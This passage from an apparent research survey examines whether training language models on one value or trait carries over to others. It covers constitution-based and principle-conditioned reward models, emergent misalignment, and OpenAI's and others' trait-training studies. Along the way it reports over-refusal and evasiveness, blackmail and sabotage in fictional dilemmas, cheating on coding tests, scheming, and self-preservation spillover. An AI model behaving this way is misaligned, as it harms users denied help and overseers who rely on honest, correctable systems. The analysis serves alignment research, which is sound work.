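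Kundu and colleagues trained one assistant on the general humanity model's scores alone, and another on scores from a reward model that had also learned from an equal number of human helpfulness comparisons. Both expressed much less desire for things like power and survival than an ordinary Constitutional AI assistant. The trait-trained reward model was used to measure this, but it had learned from the same labelling AI, so it may have missed the same problems as that AI.

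After about 250 training steps, the assistant without helpfulness data began many responses with "I am not designed to" and became steadily less helpful. Crowdworkers, who were told to penalise evasion, eventually gave it lower harmlessness scores too, although an automated measure of harm kept improving. The assistant with helpfulness data was as helpful as the Constitutional AI one and nearly as harmless.

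A reward model trained on a general principle learns only the parts of it that the training questions bring up. Helping people is surely part of what is best for humanity, but training on the general principle didn't teach helpfulness, because the questions were mostly about the AI itself and refusing to express any ambition is a fine answer to those.

Evasiveness also makes the yes-or-no tests harder to interpret. Both humanity-trained assistants declined to express opinions, so they answered "no" to nearly every statement in a large collection of personality questions, including statements about immigration, and scored about 50% on most sets. A reward model that favoured "no" regardless of the statement would also score about 50% wherever the two answers are equally often right, which may partly explain the weak results on self-identity and neuroticism.

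### Reward models that take a principle as input

Kundu and colleagues' method uses the principle only to produce the labels, so a new value requires a new reward model. Since 2025, several groups have trained reward models that receive the principle along with the prompt and response, which lets a developer change the value by changing a sentence. Researchers can then test transfer more directly by training the model on some principles and testing it on others.

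Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, wrote 200 principles, used 150 for training and kept 50 for testing. Four large language models ranked the responses under each principle, and two people checked each ranking in the test set. The reward model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, learned to reason about a principle and then rank several responses by it. On pairs of responses from the test rankings, the results were:

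| Model | Accuracy on unseen principles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no extra training | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| Qwen3, no extra training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything without principles | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything trained by imitation | 62.3% |

Training on 150 principles improved accuracy on 50 others by more than ten points. The version trained by imitation used the same data but learned to copy the correct rankings instead of being rewarded for its own, and it did worse than the untrained model. Yu and colleagues think it memorised its training examples. Whether a judgment carries over can evidently depend on how the model learns it, even when the labels are the same.

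All 200 principles came from the same authors and fell into the same five categories: content, structure, tone, logic and style. The same four language models supplied both the training labels and the test rankings, so some of the improvement could come from learning those models' preferences. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, which inflates its score on the test.

These principles are about text quality. For a more demanding test, Yu and colleagues wrote a single long principle about safety, outside the original 200, and trained an assistant on the resulting scores. The assistant still refused most harmful requests, wrongly refused slightly fewer safe ones than before, and more often offered an alternative when it did refuse. That is encouraging, given how badly Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models did on safe requests, though Qwen3 had already had safety training.

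At the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, took their principles from written feedback by human annotators. Their reward model reads a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts whether the response satisfies the principle. The score is

r = log P(yes) − log P(no)

They tested it on 487 pairs that three annotators had judged on seven qualities, including clarity, accuracy, relevance and lack of repetition. It picked the right response 91.6% of the time. A conventional reward model trained on similar data, but given no principle, scored 89.5%. The difference is about ten pairs, so the principle added little. The seven qualities are probably correlated, like the HelpSteer attributes, so a model that judges overall quality well can do well without being told which quality to judge. The qualities also resemble the principles used in training, so this isn't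 really a test on unseen principles.

On the same test, RewardAnything scored 73.5%, and *R3* (2025), a similar model that takes written scoring guides, scored 67.2%. Both models compare two responses directly and had to choose correctly with the pair in both orders, so guessing would have scored only 25%. NVIDIA's model scores each response separately, so the order doesn't affect its choice.

Wang and colleagues also scored a separate benchmark with the principle fixed at "accuracy of information", a test that bears more closely on transfer between values. The reward model chose correctly on 92.2% of the safety pairs, compared with 96.9% when it received a principle suited to each category. Either judgments of accuracy carry over very well to safety, or the model pays only limited attention to the principle. Testing it on pairs in which one response is more accurate and the other safer would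 show which explanation is right.

The principles focus on text quality partly because of where they come from. Bell and colleagues compared annotators' reasons for preferring particular responses with people's general statements about what AI should do. The annotators mostly wrote about direct and useful answers, while the general statements mentioned fairness and safety much more often. Principles drawn from ordinary feedback will therefore include few about moral values. If a reward model trained on them does well on unseen principles of style, that is only weak evidence that it would judge responses well by an unfamiliar moral principle.

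### Training on reasons instead of examples

An assistant can also learn principles directly, without a reward model in between. In Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers tried to stop its assistant Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and averaged the rate of misbehaviour over the three kinds of dilemma:

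| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with its ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Claude advises users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) The result in the second row is surprisingly poor, since every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test. Adding explicit ethical reasoning to the responses helped far more. The advice data did best with a tenth of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma rather than Claude. It also improved behaviour on a broader audit, where training on imitation dilemmas had done less well.

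Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than showing the behaviour alone, but their experiments don't fully isolate the effect of the reasons. Claude rewrote each response in the advice data to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and misbehaviour rose to 19% without this step. The rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the explanation. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found little difference between giving a smaller model reasons for its rules and giving it the rules alone.

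Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, although none of the tests resembled the documents. The timing of such training may matter. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), training on a constitution improved models' choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas only when it began at the start of pretraining rather than in a later stage of it. But Kutasov and colleagues added their documents after pretraining and still saw an improvement, so an early start isn't always essential.

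Kutasov and colleagues selected the 30 million tokens of good behaviour using an AI judge instructed to reject any misbehaviour. In a side experiment, they instead selected examples with the reward model Anthropic was then using for RLHF, and the assistant trained on those examples did even worse than the one at 15%. They believe the reward model was poorly calibrated about what good behaviour looks like in these dilemmas. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time was ordinary chat, while the tests had it acting on its own with tools such as email.

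## OpenAI's reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude to advise users facing dilemmas, and Claude then behaved better when it faced dilemmas itself. Researchers had already seen bad behaviour spread from one narrow kind of training to unrelated conversations, and in 2026 OpenAI tested whether good behaviour also spreads. One of its controls used the same training conversations but rewarded only helpfulness, which directly tested whether helpfulness carries over to anything else.

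### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell to 47.4%. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, because training on one kind of bad behaviour had produced bad behaviour in general.

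The effect also occurs in models other than GPT-4o. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the training on models from four families, including one with 397 billion parameters, and alignment scores fell in all four families.

Training on wrong answers outside code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other areas, such as health, law and car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned in each case, but not when it was trained on correct answers to the same questions. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

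Reinforcement learning had the same effect when it rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues infer that the model already represented some general kind of bad behaviour, and that the reward only strengthened it. But the effects of narrow training don't always spread this far. When they trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

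### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues explain the spread in terms of personas. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its pretraining text, and they propose that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones, which then affect its behaviour everywhere.

They looked for these characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activations into separate features, many of which people can interpret. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice. They added each one to the original GPT-4o's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour. The most influential seemed to represent a toxic persona, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed their misbehaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent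 Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open-weight models, where adding a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

These experiments show that such features can cause misbehaviour, but not that a single persona takes over in every conversation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against that idea. Before any harmful training, they measured the distance between a model's activations on each of 822 test prompts and its average activations on the training prompts. After training, the model misbehaved more on the closer prompts. The correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, cut misalignment by about half even though the content stayed the same.

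Li and colleagues also told models directly to act evil, and found an average correlation of only −0.08 between distance and misbehaviour. They conclude that emergent misalignment is different from adopting an evil persona. But the correlation was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another, so the result shows that prompted evil has no consistent relation to distance, which is a weaker finding than no relation at all.

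Dubiński and colleagues show how local the effect can be. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Later training on good behaviour can also hide the problem without removing it. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed misalignment after insecure-code training. Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on 10,000 such examples, but the misalignment still returned when the prompt asked for an answer in the form of code.

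Most of these results would fit a persona that appears more readily when a prompt resembles the training data. If that explanation is right, how far a behaviour seems to spread depends heavily on the test prompts.

### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

In June 2026, OpenAI released *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, in which Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tried the reverse of emergent misalignment. They chose fifteen traits they thought would help an assistant behave well in many settings. Some are moral values in the ordinary sense, such as truthfulness and applying the same standards to everyone. Others are closer to good working habits, such as planning for what could go wrong and fitting useful content into a short answer.

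A language model wrote each training conversation from a description of a trait and one of twelve domains, ranging from health and law to creative writing and mathematics. The instructions called for hard cases, where neither ordinary helpfulness nor a blanket refusal would be enough. In one, a user is about to publish an article about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial the assistant had cited earlier. Every conversation has its own rubric, and the rubric here rewards the assistant for plainly retracting the claim and offering only evidence the user can check.

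These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on the standard mixture. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. All fifteen traits were in the training data, so this did not test any new traits.

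### Results on other evaluations

OpenAI also tested both models on 53 evaluations that other researchers, or other teams at OpenAI, had built for their own purposes. These cover deception, cheating on tasks, health advice and several other kinds of behaviour. The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant. The error bars reflect variation across test samples, so they don't show how much the results would change if OpenAI trained both models again.

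Sixteen of the evaluations use data from real ChatGPT traffic or user reports. The model improved on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points. This implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37, so the headline figure probably overstates the change in everyday use. Still, the improvement on real data makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise artificial tests and behave well in them.

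Two further runs restricted the subject matter. In the first, all the trait conversations were about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average, with 14 significant gains and one significant loss. Its largest reported gain was on coding problems whose tests can only be passed by cheating, where the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In their summary, Jagadeesh and colleagues say they were initially surprised by how far the effect of health training extended.

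The health-only model also gained 3.7 points on the general misalignment evaluation from Betley and colleagues' original work, but this gain wasn't significant. The baseline already scored 0.840, which left limited room for improvement. This evaluation is the best-known measure of emergent misalignment, and it gives only weak evidence that training beneficial traits in one domain improves alignment more broadly.

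The second run left out all health and science conversations, and the model still improved across ten evaluations of physical and mental health. Some of these evaluations use rubrics written by doctors, so the gains don't depend only on a language model's standards for good medical advice.

### The same conversations, rewarded for helpfulness

To check whether these gains came from the trait rewards or simply from practising on difficult, realistic conversations, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. On ten representative evaluations covering alignment, health and mental health, the trait rewards produced significant gains on seven, and the helpfulness reward produced none.

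The study's most important result on transfer is that rewarding the model for helpfulness does not seem to have improved its honesty, caution or fairness, even though the training conversations were designed to bring those values up.

The helpfulness reward doesn't seem to have done any harm either, since none of the differences from the baseline came close to statistical significance after correction. By contrast, Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models trained only on helpfulness nearly always preferred the wrong response to a dangerous request. The OpenAI conversations seldom require a choice between answering and refusing, which could explain the difference. The standard training that made up the other 95% may also have kept the model's behaviour from changing.

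The null result is less informative if the extra reward for helpfulness was weak, and there are reasons to think it was. OpenAI's standard training presumably already rewards helpfulness a great deal, so the control measured the effect of adding a little more. Scores on medical questions should improve if a model becomes more helpful, but they didn't change significantly, so the extra reward may have had little effect even on helpfulness. A separate helpfulness score for all three models would show whether it had.

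The trait and helpfulness rewards may also differ in how detailed they are. The trait rubrics list what a good response to a particular conversation would contain, such as retracting the claim about the Crohn's trial. If the helpfulness reward applied one general standard to every conversation, it gave the model much vaguer feedback. Part of the trait rewards' advantage could then come from the detail of their rubrics rather than from the traits themselves. A fairer comparison would use an equally detailed helpfulness rubric for each conversation.

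The trait-trained model's other scores make this possibility harder to dismiss. It gained 4.7 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. Jagadeesh and colleagues correctly present these results as evidence that trait training does not reduce capability, but such large gains also need an explanation. Fairness and openness to correction shouldn't make a model much better at programming, but detailed feedback might if it taught the model to work more carefully in general. More careful work would also raise its scores on some of the alignment evaluations.

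Several of the fifteen traits are forms of helpfulness. One is solving the user's problem in ways that preserve people's safety and dignity, and another is understanding the user's situation correctly and giving help in a form they can use. The control therefore supports only the conclusion that adding a generic helpfulness reward to a model that already had plenty of such training did not improve its other values. Detailed training in helping people with real constraints might do better, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of training on the other traits.

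Even with these limits, the control shows that the conversations alone don't produce the gains. Kundu and colleagues' work on a "best for humanity" reward model supports a similar conclusion, since changing only the written principles changed the model's accuracy on harmlessness. OpenAI's earlier *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) also suggests that training on descriptions of good behaviour is not enough. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action and another on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one, then gave both ordinary training in reasoning. The models differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but did not differ consistently on realistic chat and agent evaluations. On a benchmark covering twelve domains, the model trained on bad examples did better.

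Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Anthropic's constitution, so the content of the documents or the training that follows must matter. OpenAI's later study rewarded the model for its own responses, which may be why the effect generalized further.

### A new subject or a new value?

The health-only run shows the same value transferring to new material, so it isn't evidence that one value carries over to another. The run held out all subjects except health, but it didn't hold out any value. Training on the health conversations could reward truthfulness, which the deception evaluations then tested in other contexts. Bai and colleagues' reward model showed the same kind of transfer when it identified harm in another system's conversations.

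The large gain on impossible coding problems has the same explanation. One of the fifteen traits is "constraint-honest pragmatism", which means pursuing the real goal without quietly breaking the rules that make the task legitimate. That is almost a definition of not cheating on a coding test. If the health conversations taught this trait, the model learned to respect the rules of medical tasks and then did the same with software. This is impressively broad transfer, and broader than one would expect from emergent misalignment research if Li and colleagues are right about the importance of similar prompts. But it doesn't show that learning honesty makes a model fairer.

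Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluations may share underlying features with the trained traits. They regard this as part of their hypothesis that alignment depends on a small number of broad tendencies. But their results would look much the same if alignment depended on fifteen separate tendencies, because training on all fifteen would improve any evaluation that depended on at least one of them.

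Leaving a trait out of training and then testing for it would separate the two possibilities. For example, researchers could train a model on truthfulness alone and test it on fairness, or train it on fourteen traits and test it on the fifteenth. Experiments that train a model on a single trait come closer to this design.

The persona explanation predicts that the fifteenth trait would improve. If rewards for several good traits strengthen one good character, that character should also have traits that nobody rewarded. Jagadeesh and colleagues' evidence for this is behavioural, though, and they didn't search for a beneficial counterpart to the toxic persona feature.

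OpenAI tested whether the trained behaviour resists pressure. Across five evaluations of physical and mental health, a prompt to give bad medical guidance lowered the baseline model's average score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. A prompt to give careful medical guidance helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model hadn't simply become less responsive to instructions.

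In another test, OpenAI trained two models on bad medical advice, the usual way to induce emergent misalignment. The average score on three evaluations outside health fell by about 0.36 in the comparison model and 0.10 in the model trained on beneficial traits. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the paper notes that reinforcement learning on the standard mixture might have given the same protection.

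### Refusals

A model can improve on many alignment evaluations by refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on these evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals remained rare but nearly doubled, from 1.5% to 2.7%.

To see whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts that both models had answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of that average came from the seven evaluations that test the trained traits, where the mean gain was about 0.20, compared with 0.06 on the other thirteen.

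Even among the thirteen, the results vary widely:

| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait-trained | Gain on prompts both answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 7.0% | 40.0% | +0.126 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 13.5% | 24.1% | +0.016 |
| Anti-scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
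| Deception in reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

The coding result is convincing because the model cheated less while also refusing less. But when refusals are excluded, the model no longer shows a gain on anti-scheming, which tests for covert actions such as secretly breaking rules, or on deception in reasoning. Extra refusals may therefore explain most of the improvement on those two.

Selecting the prompts this way could also hide a real improvement. The comparison includes only prompts that both models answered, so it drops any that the trait-trained model refused, and those are probably the ones where the baseline behaved worst. Refusing may well have been the right response to some of them, since a model that declines to help with a deceptive plan has improved. However, Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only reward models show how easily a preference for refusals can be mistaken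 for good judgment. Telling the two apart requires tests with requests that the model should answer. The rise in refusals of everyday requests suggests that at least some of the added caution was unnecessary.

### How closely alignment evaluations agree

Before training anything, Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether models that do well on one alignment evaluation tend to do well on others. They scored 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations and calculated the rank correlation between each pair of evaluations, which averaged 0.107. When they shuffled the scores at random, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the correlation is probably real but weak.

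They also used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted combination of evaluations that accounts for the most variation between models. This first component explained 28.2% of the variance. If n evaluations all had the same correlation ρ with each other, its share in a large sample of models would be

share = (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

which comes to about 13% for 33 evaluations and a correlation of 0.107. With only 13 models, chance patterns raise the figure a lot. The shuffled scores gave 15.3% to 20.8%, so the observed 28.2% is only about ten points above what unrelated evaluations would produce.

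Capability evaluations correlate much more strongly with one another than alignment evaluations do. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, and in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half the variance. The comparison may understate the correlations among alignment evaluations, because all 13 models in the OpenAI analysis came from one company, and models with similar training differ less, which tends to lower correlations.

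Some of the agreement between evaluations comes from capability, because a model that knows more makes fewer false claims. After Jagadeesh and colleagues removed the part of each score that capability could predict, the average correlation fell to 0.063. They also predicted each evaluation's scores from the main component of the others. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.288 with the actual scores, which fell to 0.165 after they removed the effect of capability.

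Evaluations of the same behaviour don't always agree. Two tests of whether a model admits that it lacks the information to answer were strongly correlated, but two tests of cheating on tasks were not. A low correlation between an honesty evaluation and a fairness evaluation may therefore be due as much to the evaluations as to differences between the values.

Other studies reach different conclusions about how unified alignment is. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) evaluated 37 behaviours and found that they form a general factor. However, it tested them all within one framework, and similar scenarios and grading may have made the scores more alike, much as AI judges' scores become more alike when they rate several criteria at once. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance but fitted the data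 poorly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well. One of the three was strictness about refusing. Stricter models do better on tests of harmful requests but worse on a test of needless refusals. Tanwar and Atanasova found the same trade-off in their small reward models.

These correlations don't measure transfer directly, because they compare finished models. Developers usually work on many behaviours at once, so honesty and fairness could rise together across models even if training on one did nothing for the other. Two values could also support each other in training but appear unrelated across models because developers gave them different amounts of attention. The weak correlations are still evidence against a single factor that controls most aligned behaviour. OpenAI's training results don't require such a factor, since fifteen traits could together improve 44 evaluations if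 each improved a few.

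## Training one trait and measuring the others

OpenAI rewarded 15 traits at once. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) instead increased 24 traits one at a time and measured the effect of each on all the others. They call a change in an untargeted trait "spillover".

Some of the traits are values, such as cooperation, care for the user, and honesty-humility, which personality psychologists treat as a single trait combining sincerity with modesty. Others are tendencies that worry AI safety researchers, such as power-seeking, self-preservation, sycophancy and willingness to help harm someone. The rest include risk-taking, certainty and three schools of ethics. Hunter and colleagues increased each trait in up to four ways:

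- a system prompt telling the model to show the trait
- eight example answers in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, with an AI judge's score for the trait as the reward

They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, which has had only pretraining, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

The reinforcement learning runs most closely resemble training an assistant against a reward model. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each of ten questions, the judge scored them from 0 to 100, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. But the judge follows a written rubric instead of learning from comparisons. The results show how training a model to score high on one trait affects its behavior on another, but not whether the judge's scores for the first trait would rank responses correctly on the second.

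### Measuring spillover

The same judge scored every model on every trait, using at least 100 test questions per trait. Spillover from a trained trait A to another trait B is

S(A → B) = (average logit for B after training A − average logit for B before) / standard deviation of B's logits

where the logit of a score s is ln(p / (1 − p)), with p = (s + 0.5) / 101. The logit stretches the two ends of the scale, where there is less room to move. A rise from 80 to 95 counts for slightly more than a rise from 20 to 50.

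Suppose cooperation training raises a model's score for cooperation from 50 to 95 on every question, and its score for punitiveness from 20 to 34. The logit for cooperation rises by 2.85 and the logit for punitiveness by 0.71. If both standard deviations are 2, cooperation has shifted by 1.43 standard deviations and punitiveness by 0.36, a quarter as far.

Hunter and colleagues also found that untargeted traits shifted about a quarter as much as the targeted one. They excluded 24 runs in which the targeted trait barely moved. Across the remaining 237, the median ratio of the average untargeted shift to the targeted shift was 0.27, and it stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and type of model. Runs that shifted the targeted trait more also tended to produce more spillover.

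The ratio ignores the direction of each shift, so random variation inflates it, and it doesn't show whether the spillover was desirable. The choice of questions, however, lowers the ratio. Before training, the researchers had the judge score every example answer on all the other traits, and they replaced questions whose answers also differed on several of them. Ordinary preference data keeps such overlaps, so it could well produce more spillover.

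Fine-tuning failed to increase agreeableness, care for the user or care for animals in either of the two post-trained models, perhaps because their scores were already high, and the study left these runs out. It therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a developer trains an ordinary assistant to be more caring.

### What predicts the pattern

Hunter and colleagues tested several ways to predict which traits would change under fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the measured spillover.

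| Prediction based on | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecast, with no theory to follow | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
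| The effect in the reverse direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

Different models trained the same way agree more closely (0.71) than the same model trained in two ways (0.42). If spillover depended only on how two traits are related, the training method shouldn't matter this much. The persona explanation of emergent misalignment doesn't account for the effect of training method either. Results from fine-tuning on honest examples therefore don't reliably predict how a reward signal for honesty will affect other values.

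The agreement across models is weaker evidence than it would be if they had learned from different examples. All three learned from the same 50 examples per trait, most of them written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so any quirk in those examples could have affected every model in the same way. In an earlier experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model on ordinary answers from three other models, and its traits moved towards those of whichever model had written the answers. The correlations were 0.90, 0.71 and 0.38, the last no better than chance. Two of the three models in the main study are also versions of the same Qwen model. The reinforcement learning runs avoid the problem of shared examples, since each model learned from its own answers, and they still agreed across models at 0.63.

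Reinforcement learning also produced more symmetric effects. The effect of training trait A on trait B correlated at 0.56 with the effect of training B on A, compared with 0.18 for fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning runs, training honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. If spillover reflects a real relation between two traits, we would expect it to be symmetric, so the reinforcement learning results are probably better evidence about the traits themselves.

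The researchers got the prediction from human psychology by having Claude Opus 5.5 turn published findings on personality into a full table of expected effects. The correlation of 0.32 rose to 0.41 for the pairs of traits most strongly related in people. Hunter and colleagues describe 0.32 as about half the predictable signal, since the models' results correlate with each other at only 0.69. Squaring the correlations, the usual way to compare explained variation, puts it nearer a fifth. Claude's predictions were about as accurate without any theory, so the human findings seem to have added nothing to what it would have guessed. Correlations in people are also the same in both directions, so they can't predict an asymmetric effect like the one between honesty-humility and narcissism.

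Across all the runs, the traits formed three groups that tended to change together. The first contains narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy. In the second, agreeableness and care for the user rise as punitiveness and spitefulness fall. The third contains honesty-humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics. The same groups appeared in all three models and accounted for about half the variation. Because honesty is grouped with cooperation and not with care, there is some reason to expect honesty training to carry over more to cooperation than to kindness. However, the fine-tuning runs alone are too few to support three groups.

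### Drift

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways unrelated to what the data is meant to teach, which Hunter and colleagues call drift. They estimate the drift in each trait by averaging how much it changes when the model is trained on each of the other traits. Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards claiming to be sentient (+0.72) and helping with harmful requests (+0.56), and away from showing care for the user (−0.99).

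Drift is easy to mistake for transfer. A researcher who trains this model on honesty and finds that it cares less about the user might conclude that honesty and care conflict, when training on almost any other trait would have had a similar effect. The obvious correction is to subtract the average:

effect due to A = S(A → B) − average of S(A′ → B) over the other trained traits A′

If honesty training had lowered care by 1.2, only about 0.2 of that would be due to honesty.

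The subtraction probably removes too much. The other traits include narcissism, spitefulness and power-seeking, so their average effect contains some real spillover. To get a second estimate of drift, the researchers fine-tuned each model on three datasets that weren't designed to teach any trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this raised compliance with harmful requests by only 0.15 and lowered care by 0.34. Across all traits, this neutral training moved the model about half as far as typical spillover did. The two estimates of drift correlated at 0.46, so they match only roughly on which traits will move.

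Qwen3.5-9B mostly drifted back towards its base version. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated with the difference between the base and post-trained models at 0.88, or 0.72 after allowing for the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the middle. Hunter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on almost anything undoes some of the post-training.

If they are right, training on one value can weaken another even though the two don't conflict. A developer might then only need to mix in some of the original training data to prevent the drift, whereas a real conflict would require choosing a compromise. OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits did mix in such data. It also gave the baseline the same amount of training, so drift common to both models couldn't count as a gain.

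Drift may also explain why fine-tuning had such asymmetric effects. If most of the change in each trait is drift, how much B changes when A is trained depends mainly on how easily B drifts, so it doesn't predict how much A changes when B is trained.

### When a harmless trait raises a harmful one

Hunter and colleagues also looked for apparently harmless traits that make a model worse in other ways. These are the largest effects of fine-tuning that were positive in all three models, averaged over the models:

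| Trait trained | Trait that rose | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Risk-taking | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Training for cooperation had the most surprising results. Besides the two effects in the table, it lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. In people, cooperation goes with the opposite of all four changes. A cooperative model might go along with whatever the user wants, which would explain why it complies with harmful requests, but not why it became more punitive.

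Part of the effect is probably drift. Compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of 0.56 when Qwen3.5-9B was trained on other traits, and by 0.15 when it was trained on neutral data. If the other two models drift in a similar way, cooperation itself accounts for between a third and four-fifths of the 0.84. Care fell by less than Qwen3.5-9B's average drift, so cooperation training may have damaged it less than most other training did.

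The researchers ran each condition only once, so nobody knows how much these figures would change if they repeated the training with a different random seed. The largest effects in a long list also tend to be ones that chance has inflated. Requiring the same direction in all three models helps, but less than three independent repeats would, because the models were trained on the same examples. The direction of the cooperation effect is therefore better supported than its size. The effect also comes from fine-tuning on examples, and because the training methods agreed only weakly, rewarding cooperation might not have the same result.

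### Fifteen values from relabelled preference data

Hunter and colleagues had answers written to show each trait. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, instead used four preference datasets that developers already train on: HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. They used a Mistral model to list the values each response expressed. For each of fifteen values, they kept the response pairs in which exactly one response expressed that value and labelled that response the better one, regardless of the original label.

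The researchers had to reverse about half the original labels for most values, including 55% for honesty. In the original data, a response that shows fairness might also be better in general, so a model trained on it could learn to judge quality instead of fairness. Reversing about half the labels weakens the link between fairness and quality, though a fair response may still differ from the alternative in length or warmth.

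Arora and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train eight models from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families, with 8 to 13 billion parameters. They then added a system prompt asking for the trained value. The table shows some of the fifteen values. Label accuracy is how often human annotators found the value in a response meant to express it. The next column shows how often the labelling model found the trained value in answers to 6,360 political writing prompts, and the last shows the change in refusals of harmful requests.

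| Value | Training pairs | Label accuracy | Value expressed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 38% | 70.6% | Up |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 84% | 24.6% | Up |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 73% | 21.9% | Down most |
| Legality | 8,543 | 94% | 20.4% | Up |
| Privacy | 6,425 | 77% | 15.1% | Up |
| Deception | 1,780 | 97% | 9.4% | Down |
| Violence | 637 | 99% | 3.5% | Down |

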